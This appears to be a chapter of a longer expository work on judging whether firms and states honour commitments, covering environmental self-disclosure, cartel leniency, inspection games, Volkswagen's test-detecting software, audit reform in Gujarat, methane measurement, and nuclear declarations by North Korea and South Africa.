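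An inspection can also directly prevent a confession. If the inspector finds the violation first, the firm can no longer use the policy and moves from the group that might disclose to the group that regulators caught. Neither point proves that inspections produced confessions in Stretesky's period, but they make his result only weak evidence that inspections had no effect.

The finding that firms disclose when they fear being caught is consistent with the finding that they disclose mostly paperwork failures. In the table, raising the detection probability from 3% to 10% would lead a firm to disclose the missing form but not the illegal emissions. A regulator could correctly report that its inspections were producing more confessions while learning nothing new about the worst violations.

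### What a small confession says about larger violations

Frequent reports of minor violations are little evidence that a firm has no larger ones. If factories with illegal emissions report missing paperwork as often as factories with legal emissions, the regulator learns nothing about emissions from such a report. The report would be reassuring if it usually came from firms that search thoroughly and fix what they find, but it would be a warning sign if firms hiding larger violations were especially keen to look cooperative.

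Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff whether a firm could reduce its inspections by disclosing hundreds of reporting failures, but got inconclusive answers. Reducing inspections in return for disclosures was not official policy, though some EPA programmes rewarded good behaviour. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest an experiment in which EPA would convince firms in selected areas that disclosing has no effect on their chance of an inspection. If disclosures of small violations then fell, that would be evidence that firms had been using them as a distraction.

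Kaplow and Shavell's model also implies that confessing to a minor violation should reduce a firm's chance of inspection only slightly. In an extended version, violations differ in severity, and the regulator chooses how often to examine firms after each kind of report. Suppose the largest possible fine is 100,000, and the reduced fine for confessing is 20,000 for illegal emissions and 2,000 for a missing form. The regulator must then examine 20% of the firms that report nothing and about 18% of those that report only a missing form. A polluter that confessed only to the form would pay 2,000 and run an 18% risk of paying another 98,000. Its expected total would be about 20,000, the same as the fine for confessing to the emissions, so it would gain nothing by hiding them. If the regulator examined only 5% of these firms, the polluter could expect to pay 6,900 by confessing only to the form,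 much less than the 20,000 for admitting the emissions.

Large violations can stay hidden for years while an offer of leniency is open. According to EPA's annual report, the truck maker Hino Motors falsified emissions data and concealed software functions from 2010 to 2019, which led to the sale of more than 105,000 non-compliant engines in the United States. Hino admitted this in a guilty plea that a court accepted in 2025, and agreed to criminal and civil penalties of more than $1 billion.

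### When accomplices are the threat

Even if inspectors are unlikely to find a violation, other firms may know about it because they took part. Competition authorities use this against cartels, which are secret agreements between firms to fix prices or divide a market, by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. The same rule for confessing still applies, but p now includes the chance that an accomplice confesses.

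Suppose the authority alone would catch a cartel 5% of the time, and the fine for each member is 100,000. A member that is sure the others won't confess faces an expected fine of 5,000 if it stays silent. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that another member will confess, its chance of being caught rises to 33.5% and its expected fine to 33,500, without any extra inspections by the authority.

The cartel's profits, however, discourage confession. Suppose each of two members expects to make another 20,000 if the cartel survives. The first to confess pays nothing, and the other pays the full fine. If both stay silent, each is 15,000 ahead on average. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses 50,000 on average. A member that stays silent while the other confesses loses 100,000. On these figures, each member does better by staying silent if it thinks the chance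 of the other confessing is below about 23%. Above that, each does better by confessing, so a rumour that one member has hired a lawyer could break up the cartel. Limiting leniency to the first member also preserves some deterrence, since firms that could all confess without being fined would risk very little by forming a cartel.

Leniency of this kind can expose large, deliberately hidden violations, which the Audit Policy seldom does. But it depends on the members distrusting each other, so a lack of confessions may only mean that they trust each other. A member that confesses also has a motive to exaggerate what its rivals did, so the authority needs documents or other witnesses to check its account.

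A firm that breaks the law alone has no accomplices to report it, but some of its employees usually know. Angelucci and Han note that schemes for employees to report wrongdoing they took part in are rare, and that schemes for companies often protect the employees involved as well. That protection gives employees less reason to confess before the company does.

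## What an enforcement record says about the next assurance

A regulator deciding whether to believe a factory's latest assurance can look up how the factory did in past inspections. A clean record is reassuring only if those inspections would probably have caught a violator.

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a factory is a violator. The factory then passes five inspections, which a compliant factory would always pass. If each inspection has a 30% chance of catching a violator, a violator passes all five about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so the chance that this factory is a violator falls to 0.17/1.17, or about 14%. If each inspection has only a 5% chance of catching a violator, a violator passes all five about 77% of the time, and the chance falls only to about 44%. The factory would have to pass about 35 of these weaker inspections for the chance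 to fall to 14%.

In the last column of the table, half of all violators hide the violation where inspectors never look, and each inspection has a 60% chance of catching each of the others. The average chance of detection per inspection, across all violators, is still 30%.

| Inspections passed | Chance of a violator if each catches 30% | If each catches 5% | If each catches 60% of half the violators and none of the rest |
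|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 49% | 41% |
| 5 | 14% | 44% | 34% |
| 10 | 3% | 37% | 33% |
| 20 | under 1% | 26% | 33% |

With a blind spot of this size, the chance stays at a third or higher no matter how many inspections come back clean. The regulator would learn more from one visit to an unexamined part of the site than from ten more of the usual visits.

Recorded violations need the same correction for the detection rate. A factory with three violations on its record has probably had about ten if inspectors catch 30% of violations, and about sixty if they catch 5%.

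Comparing two factories' records is harder still, because regulators inspect some factories more often than others. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) describes an influential model by the economist Harrington in which the regulator sorts facilities into a good group and a bad group and inspects the bad group more often. A facility that fails an inspection goes into the bad group, one in the bad group that passes has some chance of leaving, and one that isn't inspected stays where it is. This can produce more compliance than inspecting every facility at the same rate, but it also makes facilities in the bad group accumulate recorded violations faster. A facility in the good group may keep a clean record for years because it is rarely inspected, so a year without an inspection should not count as a year of compliance.

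### How firms behaved after confessing

A firm that reports its own violations under EPA's Audit Policy normally also promises to keep auditing itself, which raises the question of whether self-reporting predicts better conduct later.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had disclosed a violation with others that had not, then compared how the two groups changed over the following years. Each match was in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement history, in each of the two years before the disclosure. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities.

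Their measure of environmental performance was the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, for example from a ruptured tank. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than expected based on the comparison group. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an average of 1.7 before disclosure. Regulators also inspected these facilities 17% less often.

Among facilities with clean records, meaning no recorded violation or enforcement action in the year of the match or the two years before, those that disclosed had 23% fewer abnormal releases and 23% fewer inspections than similar facilities that had not. Among facilities with worse records, the disclosers' releases fell by 7%, which could easily be chance, and their inspections did not detectably change. The evidence that the changes differed between facilities with clean and worse records is fairly good for inspections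 (p = 0.02) but only borderline for releases (p = 0.06). These results do not show that disclosing never leads to improvement at a facility with a bad record.

Counting releases instead of violations avoids a serious bias caused by less frequent inspections. If regulators visit a factory 17% less often, they will record roughly 17% fewer violations there even if its conduct stays the same. Toffel and Short's 2007 draft raises the possibility that they also go easier on the factory when they do visit. But the release counts are self-reported too. A firm that audits itself more carefully may notice more leaks, in which case the true improvement was larger than 20%, but firms may also have learned to make their records look better without leaking less.

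In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude more broadly that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter inspection was therefore warranted.

Stafford studied hazardous waste facilities and also found that disclosers faced fewer inspections afterwards, but in her study the facilities with poor records gained more than those with good ones. She concluded that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to keep inspectors away. The two studies cover different laws and periods, so both could be right.

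EPA staff disagreed about whether to be more or less suspicious of a firm that had disclosed its own violations. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag.

### When promises to self-regulate came true

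In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when facilities that had promised to police themselves followed through, again using data on facilities under the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

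Close surveillance helped and explicit threats did not, perhaps because a threat changes who makes the promise. EPA once invited small steel mills to audit themselves and report violations before it stepped up inspections in their industry. Mills that meant to reform had reason to accept, but so did mills that only wanted to avoid trouble, so accepting was weak evidence of a mill's intentions. Surveillance affects a later decision, whether the firm spends money on keeping its word. An observer should therefore give more weight to a promise that the party made without pressure and must keep under inspection.

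### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a test case for joint promises that firms can break without punishment. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes of practice, including one on reducing pollution, and send the association an annual self-assessment signed by their chief executive. For more than a decade the programme required no outside certification.

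In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. A member could therefore truthfully say that its emissions had fallen since it signed the pledge, even though firms that never signed had cut theirs too. The industry replied in the same article by citing the programme's recognition at a United Nations summit, a new management system, and a security programme with third-party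 verification. The summit recognition is weak evidence about emissions, since the programme could easily have received it without reducing them.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains why voluntary industry pledges attract free riders. When one firm causes a scandal, the public blames the whole industry, so each firm bears only part of the damage from its own failures. Members also share the credit for the programme, whether or not they do the work. A firm with a poor reputation has the most to gain from joining, so membership is a doubtful sign of quality.

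From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to be certified by an independent third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the published version of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and finds no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

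Given these results, an observer should not assume that a certified member is cleaner or safer than it would have been without the certificate, though both studies could have missed a small effect. The certifiers mainly assessed whether a company had the required management system, and a company can have one without cutting its emissions. Certification by itself provides only impartial checks. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine such checks with pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation.

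### Honesty while little is at stake

A clever violator would behave well until cheating was worth the loss of its reputation, rather than break the rule all the time, as assumed so far. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). An observer repeatedly relies on information from a party that is either a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Some occasions matter much more than others, and after each one the observer learns whether the information was true. An enemy has reason to tell the truth when the stakes are low, because this builds the trust it needs to deceive the observer when they are high.

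A simplified version has two rounds. An enemy can gain 1 by deceiving the observer in the first round and 20 in the second, and the observer never again believes a party that has deceived it. If the observer trusts anyone with a clean record, every enemy will be honest in the first round so that it can gain 20 in the second. Friends and enemies then reach the second round with identical records, so if half of the parties were enemies at the start, half of those with clean records are enemies too.

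In this example the observer would catch any lie, but none was told in the first round, so the clean record is no evidence of whether the next assurance is true. Better checks in the first round would not have helped.

An observer who understands this will be warier, but refusing to trust anyone in the second round would not solve the problem. Enemies would then have no reason to wait, so they would all cheat in the first round, and a clean record would become excellent evidence after all. Suppose the observer must be two-thirds confident that a party is a friend before relying on it. In equilibrium, half of the enemies cheat in the first round and expose themselves. That leaves two friends for every remaining enemy, so the observer is exactly two-thirds confident in a party with a clean record. The observer then relies on such a party only one time in twenty, which makes waiting for the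 20 worth no more to an enemy than taking the 1 immediately. Friends do badly, because the observer usually turns them away in the second round, when the stakes are higher.

Sobel's enemy is an extreme case. Few firms want the opposite of what their regulator wants, and many have reasons to comply besides their reputation. But the argument also applies to any party willing to break its word for a large enough gain.

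### When a good record does not carry over

The most obvious reason to discount a record is that the new promise involves higher stakes. Suppose a factory that would cheat for a large sum cheats on small matters only a tenth of the time. An inspection that catches 30% of violations then has a 3% chance of exposing it. Five clean inspections reduce the probability that the factory is of this kind from 50% to about 46%, compared with 14% in the original example. An observer should therefore look in the record for times when the party could have gained a lot by cheating and had a good chance of getting away with it. Compliance on one such occasion may be stronger evidence than years of compliance with rules the party had little reason to break.

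A record is weaker evidence under new management because the people who earned it may no longer be making the decisions. If the regulator thinks there is a one in five chance that a new owner has changed how the factory operates, and knows nothing else about the new owner, its estimate of the chance that the factory is a violator should rise from 14% to about 22%. A bad record also becomes weaker evidence when management changes. EPA's rule on repeat violations counts similar violations at the same facility within three years, and at the parent company's other facilities within five, so the agency attributes the record partly to the site and partly to the parent company.

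A new kind of promise can also call for different abilities. A factory that has filed every form on time has shown it has competent clerks, but cutting emissions takes engineers and money. Habits sometimes carry over. Toffel and Short found that facilities with clean records had fewer toxic releases after disclosures that were often about something else. But an observer needs a reason to expect this in a particular case, especially when the new promise has little in common with the old ones, as with AI developers with long commercial histories but only a few years of safety pledges.

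A clean record may be partly a result of the inspections themselves. Short and Toffel found that firms kept their promises more often under close surveillance, so a factory that complied while inspectors came every year may not comply if the regulator rewards its record by ending the visits.

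## Auditors, inspections and outside measurement of firms

How often a regulator must inspect a factory depends on what the factory could gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources checking a party that has an incentive to break the rules.

### How much inspection deters cheating

Suppose a factory gains g on any day it breaks its emissions limit unnoticed, and loses L if an inspector catches it. (L now stands for the factory's loss, where earlier it stood for the regulator's.) The inspector visits on a fraction r of days, and each visit has a probability d of detecting a violation. A factory that violates gains g with probability 1 − r × d and loses L with probability r × d, while one that complies gains and loses nothing. On average, cheating therefore doesn't pay if

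r × d ≥ g / (g + L)

If g is 1 and L is 9, the right-hand side is 10%. An inspector whose visits catch half of all violations must then inspect on at least 20% of days. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state bound by an arms control treaty.

A heavier penalty can replace some of the visits. If the factory would lose 19 instead of 9 if caught, the inspector need only visit on 10% of days. But if his visits catch only 5% of violations, even daily visits won't deter a factory that would lose 9. He must also visit more often when cheating is more profitable, so a factory that would gain 3 instead of 1 needs a visit on half of all days.

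False alarms also raise the required inspection rate, because they reduce the benefit of complying. If each visit has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant factory, and a false accusation costs the factory the full 9, the inspector has to visit on 22% of days instead of 20%.

An inspector who finds only compliant factories may be tempted to stop visiting, and a similar problem arises with leniency for confessions. In the usual solution to the game between inspector and inspected party, both act partly at random and some cheating continues. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) considers an inspector who instead commits in advance to a randomised schedule. The inspected party then complies as long as the inspector has inspections left.

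### Visits on a known schedule

The condition has to hold every day, given what the factory knows that day. An inspector who comes every Friday visits on 20% of working days, but the factory can cheat from Monday to Thursday without risk. Picking the day at random helps, but if he makes exactly one visit a week and comes on Tuesday, the factory can cheat safely until the following Monday. He can avoid this by giving each working day a one in five chance of a visit, regardless of when he last came.

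Inspections can also be less effective when people recognise the inspectors. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the rate of checks was roughly what his model recommended. He attributes the shortfall partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

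Under the Clean Air Act, some air pollution monitors in the United States run only one day in six, on a fixed schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in these places was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard.

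Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining. A regulator could use this pattern to decide where to investigate, though it doesn't show which plants polluted less on monitored days.

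Local governments that run their own air monitors can also influence the readings by switching the monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested for this by comparing monitor shutdowns with the days when the same counties had warned the public to expect bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Some of these could have an innocent cause, for example if extreme heat both worsens the air and breaks equipment. A county could avoid suspicion by letting someone else control when its monitors are switched off.

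### Volkswagen and a test that cars could recognise

Surprise visits would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars could detect when they were being tested. US regulators relied on a laboratory test in which a car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. Instruments measure the pollutants in its exhaust, including nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

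Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car seemed to be moving. During the test, the software ran the engine in a mode that met the standards. On the road it switched to another mode, and Automotive Fleet reports that the cars then sometimes emitted more than 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US standards allowed. Compliant cars and rigged cars both passed the test, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1, and even repeated passes gave no evidence that a car complied.

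Outside researchers exposed the gap by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. A team at West Virginia University, working for the research group International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars this way. It reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.

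For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame for its cars' excess emissions. In December 2014 it announced a recall for a software update that it said would solve the problem. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its new diesel models.

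The road tests were strong evidence that the cars broke the limit, but they did not show why, and the company used that uncertainty to gain time. Its explanation became much harder to believe after its own fix failed an independent test. A regulator facing a similar excuse can ask the company to predict what the next measurement will show if the excuse is true.

The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) puts the number of rigged diesel vehicles sold in the United States at about 590,000. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty that March, the department said the company had misled the EPA, concealed facts about the cheating from regulators and destroyed documents.

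### When a factory picks and pays its auditor

Regulators with too few inspectors often rely on private auditors, who need the goodwill of the firms that hire them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The rules limit how many plants a team can audit and how many years in a row a firm can audit the same plant, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certification. In practice there was little oversight. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly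 40,000. This gap suggests many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
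- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants with the usual arrangement. The table compares the two sets of readings, with particulates (the fine solids and droplets in smoke) in the first row and all the pollutants compared in the second.

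| | Usual: auditors | Usual: repeat measurements | Reformed: auditors | Reformed: repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported nearly three quarters of plants as just under the particulate limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking too good. The repeat measurements had no such cluster, and 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. This rules out the possibility that the cluster arose because plants adjusted their equipment to come in just below the limit.

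The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The second row of the table also shows how much more a regulator could learn from a reformed audit. If auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it, auditors under the usual arrangement passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, and auditors under the reform passed about 14%. The likelihood ratio of a passing report was therefore about 1.5 under the usual arrangement and 7 under the reform. For a regulator who was 60% confident that a reading was within the limit, a passing report would have raised that confidence to about 70% under the usual arrangement and 91% under the reform.

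Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

Plants under the reform also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

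The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They also could not separate the effects of the four changes. But reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

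### Companies' methane reports compared with measurements from the air

Oil and gas companies often estimate their methane emissions instead of measuring them. They count each type of equipment and multiply the count by a standard emission rate, a method that tends to miss large, rare leaks. Aircraft and satellites can detect some of those leaks without relying on the companies.

Brown, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Ongoing Basin Emissions (COBE) Updated Final Report*, compared the methane emissions that operators in Colorado reported for 2024 with surveys by three aerial measurement companies. Two teams analysed the surveys with different models. One estimated that true emissions were 1.47 times the reported amount. The other estimated that they were 3.30 to 5.09 times the reported amount for the same facilities, and 3.81 to 5.85 times for all facilities.

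The lower estimate starts from the operators' reports. Where possible, the team asked operators what had caused each plume, and it added only emissions that the reports had probably left out. This avoids double counting, but any error in the reports that the aircraft missed stays in the total. It also gives operators some influence over the result, since their explanations can keep a plume from being added.

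The higher estimates are extrapolated from the aerial measurements without using the reports. Much of their range comes from emissions too small for the aircraft to detect, for which the team tried three data sets. Both models indicate underreporting, but their estimates of its size differ so widely that the researchers plan to reconcile them in another report, due near the end of 2026.

A common objection to such surveys is that a plume may come from routine maintenance that the company knows about and has reported. Zimmerle, Dileep and Quinn (2024), in *Unaddressed uncertainties when scaling regional aircraft emissions surveys to basin emission estimates*, point out that researchers have had little information on how often this happens. If an aircraft passes during a short maintenance job, treating that plume as typical could overstate the yearly total. Zimmerle also worked on the Colorado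 report, whose lower estimate is meant to exclude these events.

Industry groups have tended to emphasise progress. When another study of Colorado's methane came out, The Colorado Sun quoted Lynn Granger, president of the Colorado Oil and Gas Association, as saying the data confirmed that the state could cut emissions while still producing oil and gas. She may well be right, but companies can under-report their remaining emissions even as the total falls.

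Larger surveys also find more methane than official figures show, though they are weaker evidence of whether individual companies report honestly. MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, flew over regions that produce 70% of US onshore oil and gas. They estimated total methane emissions at 9 million tonnes a year (range 7.8 to 10 million). About 8 million came from oil and gas, roughly five times the EPA figure. However, the EPA figure is a government estimate, not a sum of company declarations, and each flight lasted only about two hours, in daylight.

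Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports a similar gap across 45 producing regions worldwide. The data came from a satellite that operated for about a year before its owners lost contact with it.

A working paper by Lepere, Maso and colleagues (2025) compares satellite observations with companies' own disclosures and finds that, among companies that under-reported, emissions were more than three times as high as reported. Because the ratio covers only those companies, it can't show how far a typical company's report is from the truth.

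None of these gaps proves that a company lied, since an honest engineer using the standard rates would also miss a rare leak. Colorado can act without settling whether a company lied. According to METEC, the Colorado State University centre that led the state's study, operators must either build an inventory based on measurements or apply a correction factor set by the state.

This gives operators a reason to measure their emissions if they think they are cleaner than the factor implies. Dirtier operators will prefer the factor, so the state may have to raise it as cleaner firms stop using it. According to the IEA's *Colorado Oil and Gas Methane Intensity Verification Protocol*, a certified third-party auditor must verify the emissions that an operator reports from its own measurements. If the operator chooses and pays that auditor, Colorado could end up with the problem that Gujarat had.

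### What makes a check hard to game

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of their reform depended on the others. If a central fund pays auditors but factories still choose them, little changes, because a reputation for leniency will keep bringing auditors work. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs, since the auditor will then invent the readings. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, and the outside evaluators of AI companies raise the same concern.

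A monitored party can also pay its monitor indirectly. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, describes cities that had no say in which firm ran their air quality stations. Some cities gave that firm other contracts, and measured air pollution dropped around the time they signed. A rule about who pays for a check therefore has to cover all business between the two parties, including unrelated work.

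Even in the reformed audits in Gujarat, plants still knew when the auditor would come, so they could run their pollution controls for the day. Only the repeat visits were a surprise. The Volkswagen case shows that a surprise date is not enough if the method is always the same. An inspector should vary whatever a violator could prepare for, which may include the place, instrument and conditions of the test as well as the day.

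Repeating a sample of readings makes the auditor the inspected party in the inspection game. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and doing the laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees, which an auditor could save by making up the numbers. If colleges repeat one reading in five and always detect fabrication in those they repeat, fabrication stops paying once the auditor expects to lose at least 104,000 rupees if caught, four times the amount saved. That is a little more than the fee for two audits, so an auditor who expected to lose a few future assignments if caught had good reason to do the work.

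The bonus alone was too small to have this effect. Falling from the top pay group to the bottom cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per audit, less than it could save by inventing the readings. The fear of losing future work or certification probably mattered too, and that fear depended on the repeat measurements being honest. The colleges were well placed to measure honestly, since they never competed for audits of these plants. But Duflo and colleagues followed the scheme for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over time.

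## Checking states' weapons declarations against intelligence

Weapons inspectors often have to find out whether a state has buildings it hasn't declared, whereas the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat knew which chimneys to measure.

### How inspectors test a declaration

A state that joins an arms control treaty usually must submit a declaration, a formal list of its holdings or activities. Inspectors begin by checking whether the figures are consistent. If a state says it made 100 tonnes of nerve agent, used 30 and destroyed 60, it should have 10 tonnes left. Inspectors also visit the declared sites, count and weigh what they find, take samples, and ask for records of production and destruction.

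Analysts then compare the declaration with other evidence, much of it from intelligence agencies. Satellite images can show an undeclared building, but rarely what is inside. Suppliers' records show what a state bought, though many of those goods also have civilian uses. Defectors may know what went on in a building, but some invent stories in return for asylum or money. An intercepted phone call may record officials speaking freely, but without enough context to tell what they mean. If something doesn't match the declaration, the inspectors ask the state to explain it and to let them visit the site concerned.

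A declaration can be correct without being complete. If a state lists 100 shells and inspectors count 100, the list is correct, but the state may have another 50 in a cave. Inspectors can prove the list incomplete by finding one undeclared shell, but they can't prove it complete by counting the declared ones. At best, they can estimate the most shells the state could have had, for example from the number of casings it bought, and compare that with the declaration to see how large a hidden stock could be.

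A state's declaration can be wrong even if the state no longer has weapons. If inspectors can't find the remaining 10 tonnes of nerve agent, the state may be hiding them, or may have burned them years ago and kept no record.

### North Korea's plutonium

On 4 May 1992, North Korea sent its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea said it had separated plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. That week the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted North Korea's foreign minister as promising that inspectors could see anything they liked, even facilities not listed in the declaration.

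The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from separating it. Reactor fuel contains several forms of plutonium, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. One form also decays into another element at a known rate, which shows roughly when the operators separated the plutonium. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples did not match each other, the declared history of the fuel, or the claim of a single separation campaign.

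This was strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, because it came from material North Korea itself presented. But it didn't show how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out an additional amount of "grams or kilograms", and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

Waste from any undeclared campaigns could have narrowed the range, so the IAEA asked to see sites where it thought North Korea stored waste. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited two. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, they saw only the visible storey of a military building, and later information indicated that it also had a basement. The IAEA then asked to return there and to visit another site nearby. According to a United Nations account, US satellite images showed two undeclared structures of a type usually used to store nuclear waste, with trees planted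 around them as camouflage. Former inspectors told PNNL, a US government laboratory, that the IAEA's governing board saw images of a waste area before and after it was covered with earth, grass and trees.

North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that the samples it had taken already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a better position than relying on the images alone, because the samples had come from North Korea's own laboratory, while the images were American intelligence that it could call hostile.

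On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access. The board also found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, which is more cautious than saying that North Korea had diverted some.

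The amount of plutonium North Korea had in 1992 was still unknown decades later. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (May 1994) reported an IAEA warning that inspectors had been unable to take proper samples at a reactor and might lose the ability to check for diversion. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) repeated that the agency could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test does not settle how much it had in 1992, because it had separated more plutonium before the test. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that demolishing or building over one of the disputed sites would make the amount even harder to determine.

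### South Africa's production records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and started a seventh, then took them all apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Its first declaration listed its nuclear material but not the bombs. According to South African History Online, the government hoped never to admit the programme had existed. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it on 24 March 1993.

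Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), report in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* that after de Klerk's speech the agency added nuclear weapons experts to its inspection team and widened the team's task to include the former weapons programme. The bombs used highly enriched uranium, and South Africa had only one plant that could make it in quantity. If the inspectors could account for everything the plant had produced, none would be left for a hidden bomb.

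Inspectors couldn't simply compare the uranium that went into South Africa's enrichment plant with what came out. Former inspectors explain in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* that almost all of it ended up in waste, which the operators thought worthless and hauled away. But the plant had kept detailed operating records for 15 years, and the inspectors could estimate its output from those. To check for forgery, they took small samples of the records, and laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated the ink and paper. The former inspectors told PNNL that the results all agreed.

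South Africa's openness was evidence that it was no longer hiding a bomb. The IAEA reported in 1992 that its team had visited every location it asked to see, including closed ones, and that South Africa went beyond its first offer of plant records when the team judged that offer insufficient. A state still hiding a bomb would have taken a serious risk by handing over 15 years of records, since any of them might have contradicted its story. But the openness had limits. South Africa had destroyed many records of the weapons programme itself, and *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) lists special limitations on the inspectors.

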